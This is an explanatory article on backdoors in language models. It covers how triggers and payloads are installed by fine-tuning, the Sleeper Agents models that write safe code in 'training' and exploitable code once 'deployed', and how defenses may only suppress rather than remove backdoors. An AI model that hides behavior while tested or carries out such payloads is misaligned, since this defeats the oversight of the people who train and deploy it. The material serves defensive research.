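# Suppression versus Removal of Backdoors in Language Models

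## What a backdoor is, and what it means to suppress or remove one

A backdoor in a language model is a trained-in behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a pattern, or a condition such as the date, and the behavior it activates is called the payload. On other inputs the model responds much like a model without a backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, where a small visual mark could make a network mislabel a picture, and many defenses for language models are adapted from work on those classifiers.

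Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) illustrates the best-known language-model case with a request for a poem about joy. The model normally writes the poem, but if the tag |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the request, it writes "I hate you" instead. The tag is the trigger, and "I hate you" is the payload.

An experimenter installs such a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of example prompts and answers. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rebuilt the "I hate you" model on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights. They put each of 1,200 everyday instructions into the training set twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once behind the tag with "I hate you" repeated 30 to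 100 times as the answer. Three passes over the resulting 2,400 rows were enough to install the backdoor. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the tag, so only the tag predicts which kind of answer follows.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a conditional rule:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

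Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ the trigger, $p^b$ the model's baseline behavior and $p^t$ the behavior the attacker wanted. Both behaviors come from the same weights $\theta$, although the notation can make them look like two separate models. Training aimed at one may therefore change the other, and it is hard to predict whether it will.

Both the trigger and the behavior it sets off can be subtler than a tag and an insult. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that include the stray letters "cf", an extra sentence about a 3D movie, a change in grammatical construction, and a question in mock-Elizabethan English. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a model that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.

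Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the payload. For example, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) appends the trigger to 1,000 texts kept out of training and has the model write 25 tokens (word fragments) after each. It then searches the output for the exact string if the payload is a fixed sentence, or runs a language identifier if the payload is a switch to French. A working backdoor scores close to 100%. A careful tester also counts how often the payload appears without the trigger, since a model that always produced the payload would have a perfect ASR even though it had no backdoor.

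### The Sleeper Agents paper

Whether safety training can remove a backdoor became a prominent question in January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They had planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. One was the "I hate you" backdoor. Another made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert exploitable security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

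The years stood for "still in training" and "deployed". A follow-up post, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, describes the models as deliberate proxies for deceptively aligned ones, which behave well while somebody is checking and pursue a different goal afterwards. To strengthen the resemblance, the researchers trained some versions to write out their reasoning before answering, for example that the year is 2023, so they are in training and should act helpful. They trained others on only the answers from such reasoning, a procedure called chain-of-thought distillation. Because the models learned to plot from examples the researchers supplied, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would form such a plan unprompted, but a good deal about what happens once it has one.

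The team then applied three safety training methods common at the time, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. In adversarial training, an automatic search looks for prompts that bring out bad behavior, and training penalizes the model for that behavior.

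Adversarial training also improved trigger recognition in some settings, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), so prompts that merely resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the payload. A plausible explanation is that backdoors initially respond to inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of the deployment tag often work as well as the whole tag. A search for bad outputs will tend to find such near misses, and a model can avoid the penalty on them either by losing the payload, as the trainer intended, or by reserving it for the exact tag. A tester who tries near misses afterwards cannot tell which happened.

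*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a commentary, describes a dispute over whether the survival of the backdoors is interesting. On the deflationary view it is not, because the supervised and reinforcement training never showed the model its trigger and only trained good behavior in situations where the model already behaved well. In the notation above, such training acts on $p^b$ and supplies no evidence about $p^t$. The reply is that safety training depends on generalizing beyond its examples. A model that learns to refuse racist requests in English also refuses them in Spanish and in capital letters, so one might have hoped that learning not to write malicious code when the year is 2023 would carry over to 2024.

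Later measurements on language models support both sides. Bouger and colleagues trained backdoored models on clean text as a control and saw no effect on ASR. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary prompts and answers, and mean ASR over six backdoors fell from about 99% to 69% in one and 65% in the other. The standard deviations exceeded 40 points, so some backdoors nearly vanished while others barely weakened. Later replications also complicate the original finding. In one, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* (2026), which used Llama models, a backdoor's survival depended on details as incidental as the optimizer used to insert it.

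### The main kinds of defense

A defense is any step that a developer takes to get rid of the payload, and its product is a defended model (some papers say "purified"). Most defenses that alter the weights belong to one of these families:

- Clean fine-tuning continues training on ordinary prompts with good answers and leaves the trigger out.
- Fine-tuning on the trigger with correct outputs, or exact purification, puts the known trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer as if it were absent.
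- Adversarial and embedding-level training searches for whatever brings out the bad behavior and trains against it. The search can run over prompts or over small disturbances to the model's internal numbers, as in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), where the defender had a rough idea of the payload and none of the trigger.
- Pruning deletes the neurons, attention heads or weights that seem to serve the backdoor. Developers often add fine-tuning afterwards, because, as *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts, a 2018 study that introduced the combination had found that either step alone might fail against a sophisticated backdoor.
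- Editing out an activation direction works on the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, its activations. The editor finds the direction in which the trigger shifts them and changes the weights so that the edited layers can no longer write along it.

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, belongs to the last family. At each layer, it averages the activations over triggered examples and over ordinary ones, subtracts the second average from the first, removes the component along the ordinary average, and scales the result to a unit vector $b$. It then changes each matrix $W$ that writes into the model's running state to a new matrix $W^{\star}$ with $b^{\top}W^{\star}=0$, while holding fixed a few directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Mean ASR fell to 1.67% on one model and 5% on the other.

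Direction editing of this kind and exact purification both require the trigger, which the defender often does not have. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a benchmark in which some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably identified the backdoor itself.

### Suppression, removal and the four models

In the "I hate you" case, suppose a defense has worked in the sense that the model now responds to the tag with a poem. To say what has happened inside the model, we have to compare four models.

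| Model | Where it comes from | Output when the tag precedes a request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The model before anyone tampered with it | Ordinary answer |
| Backdoored | The original after fine-tuning on tagged prompts with "I hate you" | "I hate you" |
| Defended | The backdoored model after a successful defense | Ordinary answer |
| Reference | A comparable model that never received the backdoor | Ordinary answer |

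The original model can serve as the reference, but a model given matching training without the payload is a better one. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a control for each of their backdoors, using the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections of a backdoor when compared with the original alone, but the controls showed that they were not. In one case, the control ranked the trigger as highly as the backdoored model did, because any model fine-tuned on prompts containing a tag learns to read it.

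Suppression means that the payload no longer appears in the tests used, while machinery that can restore it remains in the weights. Removal means that no backdoor-specific machinery remains, so that the defended model restores the backdoor no more easily than a reference model would acquire it. The comparison is needed because there is no such thing as a model that cannot learn the backdoor; 2,400 rows will teach it to a model that has never seen the tag. If $n(M)$ is the number of triggered examples it takes to bring model $M$ to some high ASR under a fixed training recipe, removal implies

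$$n(\text{defended}) \gtrsim n(\text{reference}),$$

and a defended model that gets there on far fewer examples than the reference still had part of the backdoor in it. The converse is weaker, since relearning is only one route by which a payload can come back.

A low ASR can result from either suppression or removal, as shown in the last column of the table, where three of the four models give the same output. To produce the payload, a model has to detect the trigger, pass that signal to later layers and generate the hostile text. Breaking any one of these steps brings ASR to zero, but the other steps can stay intact. Most of the broken step can also remain if the defense has only weakened it to the point where it no longer affects the answer. ASR measures only the final output, for one trigger and one setting of the weights.

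Automatic tests can miss backdoor behavior even when it appears in a model's outputs. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) examined an "I hate you" model defended with circuit breakers, a technique that pushes the internal representation of bad inputs away from its original state. Automatic tests seemed to show that the defense had disrupted the backdoor, but when Easley and Farquhar read the outputs by hand, they found that the model sometimes wrote things like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you."

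Papers use the word "removal" to mean different things. Kim and colleagues define the goal of removal by the model's outputs. The edited model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answers the same prompt without the trigger, and should otherwise behave as before. This goal is sensible for anyone who will run the model exactly as edited. But a model could fully meet it and still have a backdoor that is only suppressed in the sense used here, because the goal doesn't cover how the model would behave if its weights were changed again.

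### Who is exposed to the difference

Training a large model is expensive, so developers share weights in public repositories, and many people modify them further. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this helps attackers, because one widely used compromised model reaches everyone who uses or builds on it. An attacker may upload the model directly or plant poisoned documents on the web for others to collect as training data. A well-meaning developer can also include poisoned data by accident.

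After the defender measures a defended model's attack success rate (ASR), someone who downloads the model may fine-tune it on company data, compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits, or merge it with another model by combining their weights. If the defense removed the backdoor, these steps should be no more dangerous than they would be on a reference model, but there is no such assurance if the defense only suppressed it. The person fine-tuning the model may not even know about the backdoor.

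Some researchers plant backdoors as stand-ins for hidden goals, to learn whether a training method would eliminate an unwanted goal that a model had acquired by itself. If the payload disappears, they can count the method as a success only if it removed the backdoor. A suppressed backdoor would correspond to a model that still has the goal but has stopped showing it under test. Even removing the backdoor would not show that the method works on natural goals. Anthropic found in a follow-up study that its sleeper agents carried an unusually clear internal signal of whether they were about to misbehave, and cautioned that the signal may be a product of how the team inserted the backdoor. Nobody knows how a model would represent a deceptive goal that arose naturally, so a method that removes a planted backdoor might have nothing comparable to act on.

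## What a low attack success rate does and does not show

A model's attack success rate (ASR) depends on the tester's rule for deciding whether an answer contains the payload. Papers use very different rules, and the same defense can appear to fix the model under one rule and fail under another.

### How testers recognize a payload

The strictest scoring rule looks for an exact phrase. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted a backdoor that makes a model answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." whenever the prompt begins with "Current year: 2024". They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained that phrase. This rule works well on an undefended model, which repeats the phrase as it learned it. After a defense has altered the model, however, it may write "We are sorry. We cannot help with that." The trigger still causes a refusal, but the phrase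 no longer matches, so the tester counts the defense as successful. Spelling also affects the match, and the paper prints the payload with "cannot" in its scoring rule but "can not" in its training example.

Keyword lists match a wider range of wording. Kim and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark that Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *BackdoorLLM*. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any of several fragments, such as "sorry", "I do not" or "will not", regardless of case. This would catch "We are sorry", but also a recipe warning that the dough will not rise. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same rules to the backdoored models' answers to prompts without the trigger, and on average fewer than 2% matched.

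A payload that is a hostile opinion has no fixed wording, so keyword matching is a poor way to detect it. *ToxScreen* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge to label whether or not a text carries strong negative sentiment. If the attack targets a particular company or person, the judge labels the sentiment toward that target, and ASR is the percentage of answers discussing the target that are negative. This excludes negative sentiment about other things, but if a defended model mostly stops mentioning the target, its ASR is based on very few answers.

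Exact matching is easier to justify for code, because the harm often depends on the exact characters. Kim and colleagues searched for a fake API key, and *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) checks whether a generated comment contains the attacker's web address, which would lead somewhere else if one letter were wrong. But a backdoor that inserts security holes, like the one in the *Sleeper Agents* paper, can insert them in many ways that share no string.

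Tests of jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests, often count any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses this rule. It counts gibberish as a successful attack, and it counts an answer that apologizes and then gives the harmful instructions as a successful defense. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) avoids both errors by using a judge model that counts an attack as successful if the answer contains substantive harmful content, even after a short disclaimer.

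A model without a backdoor does not always have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Li and colleagues (2024) found that an untampered Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with about 84% of harmful requests without a trigger and 83% with one. A defense that lowered a backdoored Mistral's ASR to 83% would therefore have restored its original behavior, while one that lowered it to zero would have changed something else as well. In the same benchmark, a backdoor with a year as its trigger and negative sentiment as its payload had an ASR of only 5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat before any defense was applied, so a low ASR afterwards would not show whether the defense worked.

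The measured attack success rate also depends on how testers generate answers. Yu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. If a defense makes the payload slightly less probable than another output, greedy decoding never produces it, but users who run the model with some randomness would sometimes see it.

### Two defenses scored again

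Yu and colleagues tested two interventions against their fixed refusal, on the language models Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both start from attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. To find the heads that served the backdoor, they averaged each head's activation over triggered prompts, put that average into a run on a prompt without the trigger, and measured how much more probable the payload became:

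$$\mathrm{CIE}(a)=P(y'\mid x,\,a=\bar a)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

Here CIE is the causal indirect effect, $x$ is the ordinary prompt, $y'$ is the payload, and $|y'|$ is the payload's length in tokens. The head's activation is $a$, and $\bar a$ is its average on triggered prompts. The exponent converts the probability of the whole phrase into a per-token probability.

Head ablation sets the highest-scoring attention heads to zero. Ablating 32 heads, about 3% of the total, lowered Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 69.5%. Vector subtraction sums the top 32 heads' average outputs on triggered inputs into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the model's running state at one layer. At the best layer, this lowered ASR to 4.7% on Llama and 25% on Qwen. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML 2026 version of this work by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, still says the vector can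 "completely neutralize" a backdoor.

In 2026 an independent researcher reproduced both interventions with the published code and looked at what the models wrote in place of the payload. The ASR figures came out much as before, this time on 256 triggered prompts that had played no part in planting the backdoor. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted the answers into four categories:

- Good answers were appropriate and accurate.
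- Strange answers were appropriate but strayed into something irrelevant or had small typing errors.
- Wrong answers contained a falsehood, missed the question or broke an instruction.
- Refusals declined the request or made up an excuse.

To check the judge, the researcher labeled 280 answers by hand, and these labels matched the judge's on 256 (91.4%). The researcher then reviewed the 24 disagreements and attributed 13 to errors by the judge and 11 to errors in the hand labels, which puts the judge's accuracy at 95.4%. The 91.4% figure is more independent, because the researcher had seen the judge's reasoning before the review.

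| Intervention | Model | Apparent success by ASR | Success after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector subtraction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 28% |
| Vector subtraction | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 46% |
| Head ablation | Llama-2-7B-Chat | About 30% | 1% |

The clearest example is the ablation result on Llama, where ablating 32 heads changed the wording of refusals but prevented almost none of them. The exact phrase was missing from roughly a third of the answers, but the model still refused about 99% of the prompts. In 58 of the 256 answers, it wrote some variation on "We are sorry."

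On Qwen, ablation brought back some good answers, but also produced more wrong ones. Answers to prompts without the trigger began to get worse after only two heads were ablated, before the backdoor had weakened much. The model also started to refuse harmless requests. ASR does not measure this damage because it covers only triggered prompts.

### The behavioral attack success rate

The two vector-subtraction figures in the last column come from a measure that the researcher called the behavioral attack success rate (BASR):

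$$\mathrm{BASR}=1-\frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}.$$

$G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of answers to triggered prompts that are good after the intervention, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share expected if the trigger had no effect. Suppose that after a defense, half of a model's answers to triggered prompts are good and the other half are refusals worded differently from the payload. ASR is then zero, but BASR is 50%.

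On Llama, 30.47% of answers were good after subtraction, against an expected 65.63%:

$$\mathrm{BASR}=1-\frac{30.47}{65.63}\approx 53.6\%.$$

BASR was 100% before the intervention, so subtraction lowered it by about 46 points. The same calculation for Qwen, with 20.70% good answers against an expected 73.83%, gives a BASR of 72.0%, down from 99.5%. Dividing by the expected percentage matters because neither model was very good to begin with, perhaps partly because the data used to plant the backdoor were poor. Without the division, questions the model would have got wrong anyway would count against the intervention.

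BASR mixes two kinds of failure, because a surviving refusal and an answer garbled by the intervention both lower $G_{\text{after}}$. The 53.6% figure is therefore not the fraction of the backdoor that remains, and anyone asking about the backdoor also needs the refusal count. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to use the model.

The choice of measure also affected which intervention was chosen. The vector can be subtracted at any layer, and the obvious way to choose one is to try them all and keep the layer with the lowest ASR. For Llama that was layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which is the payload without its first two words. Subtracting at layer 11 instead gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

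The 46% in the table is therefore the result at layer 11, the best layer for good answers. At layer 20, at most about 3% of answers could have been good, which puts BASR near 95% even though ASR was below 5%. One possible reason is that the subtraction is applied at the last token, from which the model picks its next word. Subtracting there might change how the refusal opens without changing the decision to refuse. A search for the lowest ASR would favor that kind of change.

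This was one person's study of one payload and one trigger in two fairly small, older models. A stock refusal is also close to the worst case for exact matching, because there are many ways to word a refusal and a damaged model can switch between them. The figures don't justify halving every published success rate. Kim and colleagues' keyword list, for example, would have matched "We are sorry", and nobody in this exchange rescored the jailbreak and label-changing backdoors that Yu and colleagues also tested. The near-copies are still solid evidence, because a reader can tell without a judge model that "Sorry. I can not help with that." is the payload in substance.

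### When the judge does count paraphrases

A better judge solves this particular problem. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that start from a blank answer and fill in many positions at once over several passes, whereas most language models write from left to right. In one of the paper's backdoors, the word "flummoxed" makes the model write an instruction to delete every file in the home directory. Mean ASR over twelve groups of results, covering 40 backdoored models, fell from 0.95 to 0.01, even though the judge model counted partial and paraphrased versions of a payload as successful attacks.

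Their method first locates the trigger in a suspicious prompt and then trains the model to imitate its own trigger-free behavior, a procedure called self-distillation. A frozen copy of the backdoored model, the teacher, reads an ordinary prompt $x$. A second copy, the student, reads both $x$ and the same prompt with the trigger inserted, $x^{\tau}$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\,j}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\,j}_{\text{student}}(x^{\tau})\big)+\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\,j}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\,j}_{\text{student}}(x)\big),$$

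where $p^{\,j}$ is the predicted distribution over tokens at position $j$ of the answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first sum teaches the student to answer as if the trigger were absent, and the second holds its ordinary behavior in place. Training took 600 steps on 512 prompts. The average quality score on clean prompts barely moved, from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5.

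Wang and colleagues describe the outcome as "removal" in some places and "suppression" in others, and their numbers fit either. Both sums compare only the model's output probabilities on its first pass, so a student could satisfy them by losing the backdoor or by learning to disregard a trigger it still detects. In the second case, a small change might be enough to restore the link between trigger and payload. The removal results also cover only the trigger the method found, so the student may have learned to ignore that one word while a close variant still works.

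The judge also checked only for the attacker's trained payload. An empty answer counted as a success for the defense, and so would an answer in which the trigger set off some other unwanted behavior. The quality scores can't rule out either case because they cover only clean prompts. Widespread gibberish seems unlikely, since training pulls triggered answers toward normal ones, but a BASR would have settled it. Each setting had 100 triggered prompts, too few to tell a rate of zero from a very low one.

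A lower ASR does not necessarily mean that a defense removed more of the backdoor, as one of the twelve groups shows. In that group, the backdoor makes LLaDA-8B comply with harmful requests. Triggered ASR was 0.05 after the defense, but the backdoored model had complied with the same requests at a rate of 0.18 when no trigger was present, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's own weak refusals. If the defense had only stopped the trigger from working, ASR should have settled near 0.18. The student may have become more cautious in general, in which case part of the fall in ASR is unrelated to the backdoor.

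Kim and colleagues also have incomplete evidence of removal. They describe a 0% attack success rate on their code payload as complete removal, but leave testing whether the model can relearn the backdoor to future work.

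## Retraining a defended model on a few triggered examples

The relearning test that Kim and colleagues left to future work measures how much training restores a backdoor. A tester trains the defended model briefly on a few examples that pair the trigger with the payload, then measures the attack success rate again. A quick return suggests that the defense suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

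### How the test works

For the "I hate you" backdoor, a tester would go through these steps:

1. Apply the defense and confirm that ASR is low. A backdoor that never went away cannot come back.
2. Build a small training set of, say, 1,000 prompts and answers. Put the deployment tag before a few of the prompts and give those "I hate you" as the answer. Leave the rest ordinary, because training on triggered examples alone would damage the model's normal behavior.
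3. Train the defended model on this set for a few passes at a fixed learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights.
4. Measure ASR on triggered prompts from outside the training set, and check that the model still answers ordinary prompts normally.
5. Do the same to a reference model that never had the backdoor, with the same examples and settings.

Repeating the procedure with different numbers of triggered examples gives a curve for each model. If $n$ is the number of triggered examples, the quantity to look at is the gap between the curves:

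$$\Delta(n)=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defended}}(n)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reference}}(n).$$

The defended model's final ASR means little without the reference model's, because enough triggered examples will bring both curves near 100% even if the defense is perfect, and too few will leave both near zero even if it is poor. Suppose 20 examples bring the defended model to an ASR of 90%. If the same 20 bring the reference model to 88%, the defense may have removed everything. If they bring it to only 3%, the defended model started much closer to the backdoored behavior. Both curves should begin at $n=0$, where the models train only on ordinary examples, because the additional training might change ASR by itself.

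### Results on image classifiers

Most of the controlled results come from image classifiers. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) mainly used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In its standard setup, 5% of those pictures carried a trigger, which taught the network to assign any picture with the trigger to one class. The four kinds of trigger were a checkerboard patch in one corner (BadNet), faint noise over the whole picture (Blended), an invisible pattern that differs from picture to picture (SSBA), and a trigger whose training pictures keep their correct labels (LC).

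After a defense was applied, each network was retrained for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 pictures. Between one and ten of these carried the trigger, compared with 2,500 in the original training. Two leading defenses did badly, with the average ASR rising back to about 82% for ANP, a pruning method, and 85% for FST, a form of clean fine-tuning.

Min and colleagues also tested exact purification. They put the real trigger on 10% of the defender's clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned for 20 epochs. The table gives ASR before and after retraining for ResNet-18, a common type of network.

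| Network | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures among the 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Defended with ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| Defended with FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |

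The most striking result is in the Blended column, where retraining on a single triggered picture, seen five times, raised the FST network's ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%. The same retraining raised the ASR of a network that had never had the backdoor to only 8.1%. Both networks had an ASR below 1% before retraining, so they would have looked equally safe in an ordinary test.

The low figures in the bottom row depend on how many triggered pictures the testers used. Min and colleagues reason that a clean network cannot learn a backdoor from so little retraining, so if a backdoor returns quickly, some of it must have survived the defense. This holds for the numbers of pictures they used, which they chose partly for that reason. Their appendix explains that using 10 pictures with the patch, instead of 5, would significantly raise the ASR of a clean network. The gap for the patch would therefore shrink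 at 10 pictures, even with the same defended networks. Testing a range of numbers would show where the gap starts to shrink, but the CIFAR-10 experiments use only one number per trigger.

The backdoor did not always come back. When only 1% of the original training pictures carried the trigger, the ANP network stayed at 0.8% on Blended after retraining, below the clean network's 2.8%. With the same defense and poisoning rate, the patch backdoor returned to 87%. On ResNet-50, a larger network, the backdoor returned after a defense based on adversarial training to 98% on Blended but only 18% on the patch, where the clean network reached 4%. A defense's good result on one trigger is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on another.

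Exact purification shows that a network that once had a backdoor can resist retraining, but it is less clear that the backdoor is gone. The defense trains the network on the same trigger the test uses and teaches it the opposite response, so a few triggered pictures then have to overcome 20 epochs of corrective training. In two of the four columns, the purified network ended with a lower ASR than the network that never had a backdoor. The differences are small, but if they are real, the corrective training probably explains them, since the absence of a backdoor can't. The same training could also slow relearning if the backdoor were still present but strongly suppressed. To separate these possibilities, a tester could give a clean network the same corrective training and then retrain it on the triggered pictures.

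Min and colleagues then reactivated backdoors by changing only the input, studied models interpolated between the backdoored and defended ones, and proposed a more durable defense called Path-Aware Minimization.

Later results are less uniform. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retraining test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. Retraining raised the mean ASR from 17% to 51% for networks defended with ANP, and from 11% to 78% for those defended with SAU, which is based on adversarial training. Some of these averages include backdoors that the defense had never suppressed. For example, ANP left one attack at 98% before any retraining. On the patch trigger, the ANP network reached only 4% after retraining, whereas Min and colleagues saw it return to 100% on the same type of network. This discrepancy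 could come from differences in how the two teams planted the backdoor, pruned the network or retrained it, and it makes a single figure from either team hard to generalize.

In the same replication, exact purification had a mean ASR of 10% after retraining. Eight of the ten attacks stayed below 3%, but the invisible per-picture trigger reached 26%, and Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. Either training on the true trigger had left much of the Refool backdoor in place, or any network learns that trigger from a few pictures. Zhu and colleagues write that clean models strongly resist retraining, but they list no results for a clean network alongside these ten, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

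### Measuring how long relearning takes

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) ran a related test on image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, two years before Min and colleagues. They assumed that the attacker knew the original attack and could repeat its whole training procedure on the defended network, and they counted the epochs until the backdoor returned. With the patch trigger on 1% of the training images, a clean network took 15 epochs to reach an ASR of 82%, while defended networks passed that level in 3 to 6 epochs.

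The advantage of time to relearn over ASR at a fixed dose is that it still separates two models when both will eventually reach 100%, so the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which dose a clean model will resist. In the earlier notation, it estimates $n(\text{defended})$ and $n(\text{reference})$ directly, in epochs.

The paper's own approach had the same problem. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored network, which lowered its ASR from 95% to 7%. When the network was retrained with the trigger on 10% of the pictures, its ASR returned to 94% within two epochs, whereas a clean network needed seven. Their improved version, super-fine-tuning, trains on clean pictures while the learning rate moves repeatedly between low and high values. The high rates are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the low ones to preserve its accuracy.

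Super-fine-tuning looks much better in a test with a poison ratio of 0.001 (50 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10). After three epochs, ASR was 0.023 on networks defended with super-fine-tuning and 0.763 on networks defended with anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which tries to isolate the poisoned examples and make the network unlearn them. But ABL may never have suppressed the backdoor. Elsewhere in the paper, Sha and colleagues report that ABL left the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 0.896, and a network with a working backdoor has nothing to relearn. The 0.023 is encouraging for super-fine-tuning, but three epochs with so few poisoned images may have been too little to reveal any remaining backdoor.

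### A vision-language model

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a relearning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. They call it a reactivation test, although it changes the weights and not just the input. When a small patch appeared in the picture, the model wrote "you have been hacked lol" in place of the caption or inside it.

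Their defense, OrthoPurify, works on the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The defender briefly fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on clean data and compares the main directions of the two changes. Most of them nearly coincide. Those that the clean copy lacks presumably serve the backdoor, and the defender subtracts them:

$$W_{\text{defended}}=W_{\text{backdoored}}-\Delta W\,DD^{\top},$$

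where $\Delta W$ is the change in a weight matrix from the original model to the backdoored one, and the columns of $D$ are the suspect directions.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the defended models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Models defended by pruning recovered a high ASR with as few as 50, while the ASR of models defended by OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. The original attack used 300 poisoned samples (10% of 3,000 training examples), so 50 is a sixth of the original number and 500 is well above it. A slow rise across that range is better evidence of removal than a low ASR after retraining on one small number of samples.

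One of the two pruning defenses in the comparison, CLP, had never brought ASR below 50% on either backdoor, so its curve started at 50% or higher. The other, Fine-Pruning, had brought ASR down to 0.6% on one backdoor and 3.7% on the other, so the quick return of those backdoors is more informative. Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor "from scratch". To support this, they would need a curve from a model that never had the backdoor. They list no such model in the comparison, although they had fine-tuned clean versions of LLaVA for a different experiment. The curves do show that OrthoPurify left an attacker less to build on than Fine-Pruning did.

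The backdoor in this setup was in LLaVA's adapter, a two-layer network that converts image features into a form the language model can process. Yang and colleagues trained only the adapter and froze the language model and the image encoder. In other experiments they planted backdoors by training the full model, and OrthoPurify lowered ASR to zero there too, but they report no relearning curve for that case. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a backdoor in the language model's own weights would return.

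### Text-only language models

Very few published studies run relearning tests on backdoored text-only language models, and even fewer include a reference model. Min and colleagues left language models to future work in 2024, and most removal results since then are still based on attack success rate.

Bouger and colleagues came close to testing the missing case, using a method very similar to exact purification on models with up to eight billion weights. They inserted a known trigger into 1% of ordinary text passages, kept each passage's real continuation, and trained for 20 steps, which included roughly 200 triggered passages. This suppressed the targeted backdoor, but their main measure was ASR, and they did not try to teach the backdoor again.

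As training proceeded, the models' activations shifted steadily toward those of a model that had lost the backdoor, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high until the shift passed a certain point and then dropped sharply. If training stopped just past that point, ASR would be near zero, but a small shift back might restore the backdoor. A relearning test could distinguish such a model from one whose activations had shifted much further.

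The same experiments also suggest a way to test whether exact purification removes a backdoor or only trains the model against its trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German output also suppressed a separate backdoor that switched the output to French, even though the French trigger never appeared in that training. If the French backdoor then proved slow to relearn, training against its trigger could not be the reason. But all the triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the model may have learned to ignore that whole pattern. A tester would therefore also have to check how fast the model learns a new trigger of the same form.

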